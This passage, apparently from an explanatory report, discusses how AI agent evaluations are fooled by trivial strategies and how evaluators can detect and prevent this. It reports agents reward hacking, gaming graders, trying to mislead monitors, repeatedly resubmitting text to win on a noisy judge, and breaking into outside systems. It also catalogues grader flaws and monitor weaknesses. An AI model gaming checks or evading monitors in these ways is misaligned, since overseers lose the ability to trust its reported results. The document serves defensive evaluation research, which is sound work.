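| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three perform similarly on the real task, but the large network can memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. The first layer of the language model ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have been more accurate only because it made individual words easier to identify.

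A similar control could test a lie-detecting probe that an agent submits. If the data contain ten answers on each of 100 topics, an evaluator could give each topic a random label, shared by its ten answers, and retrain the probe. A high score would mean that the probe can memorise topics, so the evaluator would need to test the original probe on new topics.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe results. But the random labels have to be chosen well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task. This makes the task unlike language, and the best model for it just memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other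 measures still got 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Selectivity alone would have ranked it worst in the comparison.

A control is more informative when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a model's internal state from some point in its reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, and position alone can't explain that gap.

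### Re-running the method on new data

How well a method that relies on a shortcut does on held-out data depends on whether those data contain the same shortcut. The pneumonia detector and the hacked runs in *BAITBENCH* did much worse on new data, while Wen and colleagues' exploits did well on theirs. A legitimate method can also fail on new data that lack something it needs.

| Method | Score on new data | Example |
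|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that the new data lack | Falls | Recognising the hospital, tested on X-rays from Indiana |
| Shortcut that the new data share | Holds | Counting answers, tested on AIME problems |
| Real method that still has what it needs | Holds | The agents' best chat method, tested on mathematics |
| Real method that lacks what it needs | Falls | The agents' second chat method, tested on coding |

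An evaluator who sees only the score can't distinguish the first row from the last, or the second from the third. A better test changes only the suspected feature. For the mathematics testbed, the evaluator could keep one solution to each problem and discard the others. This would stop a program that relies on counting, but a model that can judge a proof could still do so.

Wu and colleagues used such a test to find out why random rewards had worked. They suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 during its original training. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

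They then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on these problems. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The improvement with correct rewards shows that the model could learn from these problems, so random rewards did not fail just because the problems were too hard.

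Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised answers explain the earlier gains. This is plausible, but long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in ways other than age. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because another study found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

Held-out tests have similar problems in programming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with most of the test cases, and hid up to ten per problem. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one might have memorised the visible answers. Of the 14 submissions that did this, seven were reward hacks and three used rules of thumb that didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

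The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a rule of thumb, because the benchmark's test cases didn't cover enough of the problem. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gap.

### Reading the transcript

The agent's transcript can show things that a score can't, such as a learning rate of zero, a script that tallies final answers, or 50 runs that differ only in their random seed. But the median transcript in HackBench, Li and colleagues' collection of hacked research runs, is over a million characters long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 12 hours, so evaluators increasingly use AI monitors.

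HackBench tests how well monitors find the hack in a transcript, which is typically one command among 264. The monitor reads the whole transcript, with its commands numbered, and returns the numbers of those that carry out the hack. Scores are averages over all 169 transcripts, only 41 of which contain natural hacks.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
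| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

F1 penalizes a monitor for flagging innocent commands as well as for missing hacks, so the best monitor's score of 64.9 doesn't mean that it misses a third of the hacks. If a transcript has one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, its F1 for that transcript is 67, yet a person checking the flagged commands would find the hack immediately. Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the scores don't show how often a monitor would flag an honest agent.

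The way Li and colleagues collected the hacks could also have affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidate natural hacks, which may have raised its score as a monitor. GLM-5.2 wrote the inserted hacks but still came last, so writing them gave it no obvious advantage.

Tests of monitors need trivial baselines too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a monitor has to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. In many of them, the labelled step is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is nearly always right. On one set of 34 failed runs, rules based only on position could reach 88%. When the researchers kept only failures whose decisive step they could verify by replay, such rules did little better than chance. On HackBench, flagging every command would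 give perfect recall, but the average F1 would be below 9 because hacking commands average only 4.4% of a transcript. The monitors in the table are clearly doing more than flagging every command.

Monitors did much better in Gabor and colleagues' study, where the judge read only the problem and the final program. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program, which had an adjustable setting, and missed no hacks that the researchers know of. On nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it wrongly flagged two programs and missed two hacks, though most of these errors were debatable.

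Those results come from few cases. The submissions used to test the judges contained 12 true hacks, and the reported rates imply that only about four of these were on the clear problems. People checked every submission that a judge or another test flagged, but only a sample of the rest, so a hack that no method flagged could have gone unnoticed. Gabor and colleagues also expect hacks to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complicated goals.

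Trivial strategies are in the category where judges and people are most likely to disagree. Gabor and colleagues classify a program that always returns 0 because 0 is usually right as a "heuristic solution" rather than a reward hack. Heuristic solutions made up 20.7% of Claude Code's submissions on the clear problems, while hard-coded answers made up 2.1%. A judge instructed to report only blatant cheating would not report most of the programs that didn't do the intended work.

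A judge who knows what the research was meant to show should be able to tell easily from the final code that a program only counts answers. But if an agent tried several random seeds and kept the one with the best result, the code it submits may look normal, and the judge would then need the transcript to detect the selection.

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises many false alarms when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's results for a GPT-5 judge on more complex tasks, where it missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, close to the 2% of submissions that Chen and colleagues confirmed as cheating. The judge would catch about 17 of them and flag about 45 honest runs, so only about one in four flagged runs would contain a hack. An evaluator could scramble the key ingredient in those 62 runs, which would take far less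 work than doing so for all 1,000.

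## Designing evaluations that trivial strategies cannot pass

Evaluators can try the trivial strategies before any agent starts, while they can still change the task. This takes less work than figuring out whether a score means anything after an agent has submitted its work.

### Running an agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of its requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. The grader then checks the company's database and counts the task as a success if nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

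WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a similar flaw. On tasks whose expected answer was "N/A", the AI judge accepted an empty reply.

Zhu and colleagues used such cases to develop the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

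The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents always fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept passing one type of task because there was an unintended route to the target. Another check searched a log for a trace that a real attack leaves, but the trace could appear even when the attack had failed. Fixing the flaws lowered the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

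Some newer benchmarks report a do-nothing score at release. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks that people might delegate, and reports that an agent passes none of the 397 tasks if it sends one uninformative reply and stops. This result rules out only one trivial strategy. An empty submission would also fail the weak-to-strong mathematics task in the earlier example, but counting answers had a PGR of 0.88 on that task.

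A research task therefore needs several trivial baselines, and an evaluator can use the best baseline's score as the zero point of the scale. In that example, the ceiling was 85% and counting answers was 82% accurate. With 82% as zero, the honest method's 66% becomes (66 − 82)/(85 − 82), or −5.3. A method can beat counting by at most three points, which is too little room to measure progress, so the evaluator should change the data rather than the scale.

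Impossible tasks can also help detect cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of coding tasks altered so that no legitimate solution can pass, so any pass is evidence of cheating. Including a few such tasks among the ordinary ones would show whether an agent is willing to cheat, though not whether it cheated on the others.

### Auditing the grader with another agent

A do-nothing agent takes minutes to run, but checking a grader line by line takes much longer. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the checking with BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack maps how the benchmark computes scores, searches for flaws, and builds an exploit to confirm that the flaws matter. The exploit can use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal run.

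The search covers eight kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Persuadable judge | Text in a submission can influence an AI judge |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts keywords in place of an answer |
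| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The grader believes output that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Most of the eight kinds of flaw allow tampering or leaks, but trivial strategies depend mainly on weak text matching and gaps in scoring logic, so many of these strategies would still work on a secure grader.

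Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the repaired benchmarks. Only four of the ten repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that resisted repair had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

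On the four better-designed benchmarks, the two agents took turns attacking and repairing for up to three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a different attacker might still find some. The creators of Terminal-Bench 2.0 spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an agent try to cheat on all of them. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, they still acknowledged that the benchmark might have flaws.

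An audit can also check whether the parts of a task are consistent with each other. The tool in *AgentSuite* compares the user's request, the agent's tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules. This could catch a mismatch like the one in τ-bench, where the request called for a refusal but the scoring rule checked only the database.

### Balancing and pairing the data

These audits mostly examine the machinery around a task. Counting answers worked because of the data, and that requires a different kind of repair.

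Balancing the labels removes the advantage of a constant answer, but they must also be balanced within every group that an agent could recognise. In the invented coding example, half the programs were correct overall, but 75% of model A's were. To remove that cue, an evaluator could discard programs until each model had equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones at each level of difficulty, which would leave 200 of the 400.

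Each yes-or-no cue, such as whether a program has comments, doubles the number of combinations to balance, so ten cues create 1,024. The evaluator also has to know about a cue to balance it. Wen and colleagues had thought of difficulty but not of which model wrote each program.

Paired items are often a better fix. Each pair contains two items that are as similar as possible but have opposite answers, as in Niven and Kao's reversed claims. The evaluator can give credit only when a system gets both right. The table compares this with ordinary scoring, assuming the mistakes of the last system listed are independent.

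| System | Accuracy on single items | Share of pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer, or a cue that both items share | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 25% |
| Classifier with real skill | 80% | 64% |

τ-bench could pair each request to change a non-refundable ticket with the same request for a refundable one. An agent that did nothing would fail every pair.

For the mathematics data, the evaluator could keep one right and one wrong solution to each problem, so that every count would be a tie. In a stricter version, both solutions would end in the same number, but one would contain an invalid step, so a model would have to follow the reasoning to tell them apart. Such pairs take a lot of work to make because somebody has to check each step. Editing a solution can also leave detectable traces, as it did in the abstention benchmarks described earlier, so the evaluator should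 still run a partial-input baseline on the finished pairs.

### Adversarial filtering

Balancing and pairing are hard to do when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Adversarial filtering instead removes whatever items a simple classifier finds easy. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version, AFLite, for a test of common sense. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside.
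2. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
3. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and test it on the other.
4. For each item, calculate how often the classifiers got it right when it was in the test part.
5. Remove the items with the highest rates, and repeat until few easy items remain.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied the AFLite filter to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A leading model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. The researchers also trained models on filtered data and tested them on HANS, where a model that assumes shared words imply shared meaning gets the wrong answer.

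| Training data | Word overlap | First narrower rule | Second narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000 items) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third of SNLI | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered third of SNLI | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The model trained on filtered data did better than one trained on three times as much unfiltered data, which is good evidence that AFLite removed shortcuts. But on a separate test of who did what to whom, the model trained on filtered data scored 69.9%, compared with 72.6% for the one trained on all the data.

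Filtering a test set is riskier than filtering training data. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with 18 models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% (guessing gets about 33%). The models' rankings depended on which model did the filtering, and a model usually did especially badly on data it had filtered itself.

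The filtered sets also contained a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. To see how this can happen, suppose 500 of 10,000 items have the wrong label. A good classifier gives those items the right answer, which counts as a mistake, so the filter keeps them. If the filter also removes 80% of the other 9,500 items, 1,900 remain, so 21% of the new test set is mislabelled and a perfect reader would score 79%.

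Another objection is that an item may be easy because the filtering model has the skill the test is meant to measure. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can remove all coverage of such a skill. If the filtering model can spot obvious lies, for example, the filtered test will contain only subtle ones, and a detector that catches every obvious lie might look useless.

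Filtering with a model that sees only the suspected cues, such as an answer's length and how much it hedges, seems safer because that model can't remove items based on an understanding of them. But neither version of the filter would reliably stop an agent from counting answers, because the filter checks each solution separately and the shortcut appears only when several are compared.

### A worked design: the August 2026 study

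Chen and colleagues combined several safeguards in their August study, in which agents trained alignment failures out of small models. For each of ten failures, the agents worked to improve three to five benchmark scores at once. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests in three ways.

For each benchmark, the researchers took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score and calculated what share of it a method closed. They then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that fails to improve on even one benchmark therefore gets an overall score of zero. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical methods.

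| Method | Share of gap closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves all three equally | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Barely improves one | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Doesn't improve one | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In one experiment, a team of agents working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, saw only one benchmark's score. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. The main study's scoring would have given this method zero.

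Agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test items. This blocks exploits that count answers across many solutions to the same problem, as long as the evaluator gives the model one solution at a time.

The hidden benchmark differed more from the visible ones for some failures than for others. For hallucination it was a different dataset, but for power-seeking it was other games from the same collection, which is a weaker test. The researchers also used the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to study further, which could favour a method that scored well by luck. They therefore tested the chosen methods again with Petri, which runs test conversations, and did not use those results to select methods. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

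### What the capability check misses

A model can look safer because training has damaged it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every submission on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise formatting instructions. They rejected a model if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

This check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. If the untrained model follows 70% of 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the interval extends about 6.4 points either way. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two overlap until the drop reaches about 13 points.

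Because of this gap, the reported methods for all ten failures passed, even though each lowered scores on the formatting test, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would make the check more sensitive without adding prompts. Suppose the trained model fails 20 prompts that the untrained model passed, and passes four that the untrained model failed. The net drop is eight points, which the overlap rule would miss. But if training had made no difference, the 24 changes should split about evenly between new failures and new passes, and a split at least this bad would happen less than once in 1,000 tries.

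Another limit, which Anthropic mentions in its summary of the study, is that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The study's jailbreak experiments needed an extra check on harmless requests because a model can refuse to help with cooking and still do well at arithmetic.

### Writing up the method first

The system locked each agent's short paper about its method before any results came in. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out an important detail.

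This would make it harder for an agent to present answer counting as "consensus-guided weak-to-strong transfer", because it would have to describe the counting step before knowing the score and couldn't change the explanation later. But the monitor that approved methods checked only three rules, which prohibited copying a stronger model's behaviour, using benchmark data and generating data with a larger model. A trivial method that broke none of these rules could still pass the monitor if its paper described it accurately, so the researchers depended on the scoring to make it fail.

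Cheating was confirmed in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and most of these were the lucky re-runs described earlier. Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor, and some fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked. None became a method that the study reported.

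The true number may be higher, because the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since this model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

### Is it futile to patch shortcuts?

Wen and colleagues' agents kept finding new hacks after each patch, and BenchJack got around most single-round repairs. However, the August study is evidence that capable agents will not always find another way and that patching can do more than hide the problem. Its agents ran a newer Claude model and proposed 1,601 methods, and the best methods also worked on hidden benchmarks for all ten failures.

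The two Anthropic studies used different tasks and models, so they can't be compared directly. The single-benchmark experiment is more informative because it used the same kind of agent under mostly the same rules. The best method from agents that saw one score was useless elsewhere, while the best methods from agents that saw several scores carried over. This suggests that the design of the evaluation made much of the difference.

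Patching therefore seems worthwhile when it removes the conditions that a family of exploits needs. Banning one way of counting answers would leave an agent free to find another, but hiding the test items stops every version. BenchJack's results fit this pattern, because repeated repairs worked on benchmarks with a sound basic design and mostly failed on the rest. A hidden benchmark can still share a shortcut that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic concluded from the April study that people need to inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

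### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, but their effects have been modest. The rule against shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* lowered the rate of reward hacking by 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 10, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though the increase could be due to chance.

Making agents label their own attempts as valid or invalid didn't help either. With only 71 labelled runs and 63 unlabelled ones, the experiment could have missed a real reduction of around 15 points, but its results give no reason to expect one.

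The researchers had tried the labels because a pilot looked promising. Agents with few rules cheated in two of three runs, but in none of three when an added line told them to log their experiments. However, if two of six runs involve cheating regardless of the instructions, both will fall in the group without logging one time in five by chance. The main experiments used logging throughout, and agents still hacked in more than half of the runs.

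### When the score stops rising

Agents may do better research when they can no longer raise their score. In 2026, Arcadia Impact, which studies automated alignment research, ran teams of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time. Each team submitted about 200 results to a hidden metric and a shared leaderboard.

In one task, agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive further training. The metric was too easy, and submissions reached the top of the scale almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. Arcadia Impact considered this its most successful run, and suggested that because the agents could no longer pursue a higher score, they were free to work on the task's intended goal.

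In another task, agents collected evidence for a blog post that an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had decided that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of getting a high score by luck. The researchers asked for better science, but the agents mostly went on chasing the score. One agent started collecting real data after a restart, then went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

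These cases can't show that the saturated metric caused the better work, because only one task had a saturated metric and the tasks also differed in how clearly anyone could define success. The idea is still worth testing, since evaluators could easily cap a score on purpose.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that a cap would sacrifice little safety. They ran Petri, where lower scores are safer, on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Almost all of the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard, though the researchers tested only four methods for each failure.

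A cap has to be higher than any score a trivial baseline can reach. If the cap on the mathematics task were a PGR of 0.8, an agent could count answers, get full marks and stop.

### Rewarding agents for reporting a shortcut

An agent that finds a shortcut usually has nothing to gain by reporting it. In the earlier example, agent A reported the answer-counting rule and submitted its honest method, so it scored 0.24 while the others scored 0.88. An evaluator could change this by giving credit for such reports.

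The closest published test gave agents a way to report problems but no reward for doing so. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy prohibiting particular hacks, and some had both.

| What the agents were given | Runs with reward hacking |
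|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| One sentence against reward hacking | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Each figure comes from 360 runs. Agents with both solved about as many problems as agents with neither, so they weren't simply giving up. Almost all of the reports (99.4%) identified a real fault. With both, six models stopped hacking completely, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases.

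The results may not carry over to trivial strategies in research. A faulty test can reject a correct program, which gives an agent an obvious reason to complain. A research agent that finds a shortcut has no such reason, because the shortcut gives it a good score. Gomez also included only models that hacked in at least 8% of runs without safeguards.

Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. OpenAI made the proposal after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. No published experiment appears to have tested a reward for reporting a trivial solution to a research task.

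For an agent that tries to maximize its score, such a reward would have to make reporting an exploit worth more than using it. Suppose evaluators catch 30% of exploits and give them zero. Submitting the answer-counting rule then scores 0.7 × 0.88, or about 0.62, on average. An agent that reports the rule keeps the 0.24 it scores without it, so the reward would have to be more than about 0.38.

Rewarding reports could attract false ones, but these would be fairly easy to check because the agent would submit the trivial program with its report and the evaluator would run it. If the program scored 0.88, the evaluator would then only need to determine whether it did any of the intended research. Rewarding only the first report of each shortcut would discourage duplicates. Reports should go privately to the evaluator, since Vaid's experiments suggest that posting a high-scoring exploit on a shared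 forum would lead other agents to copy it.
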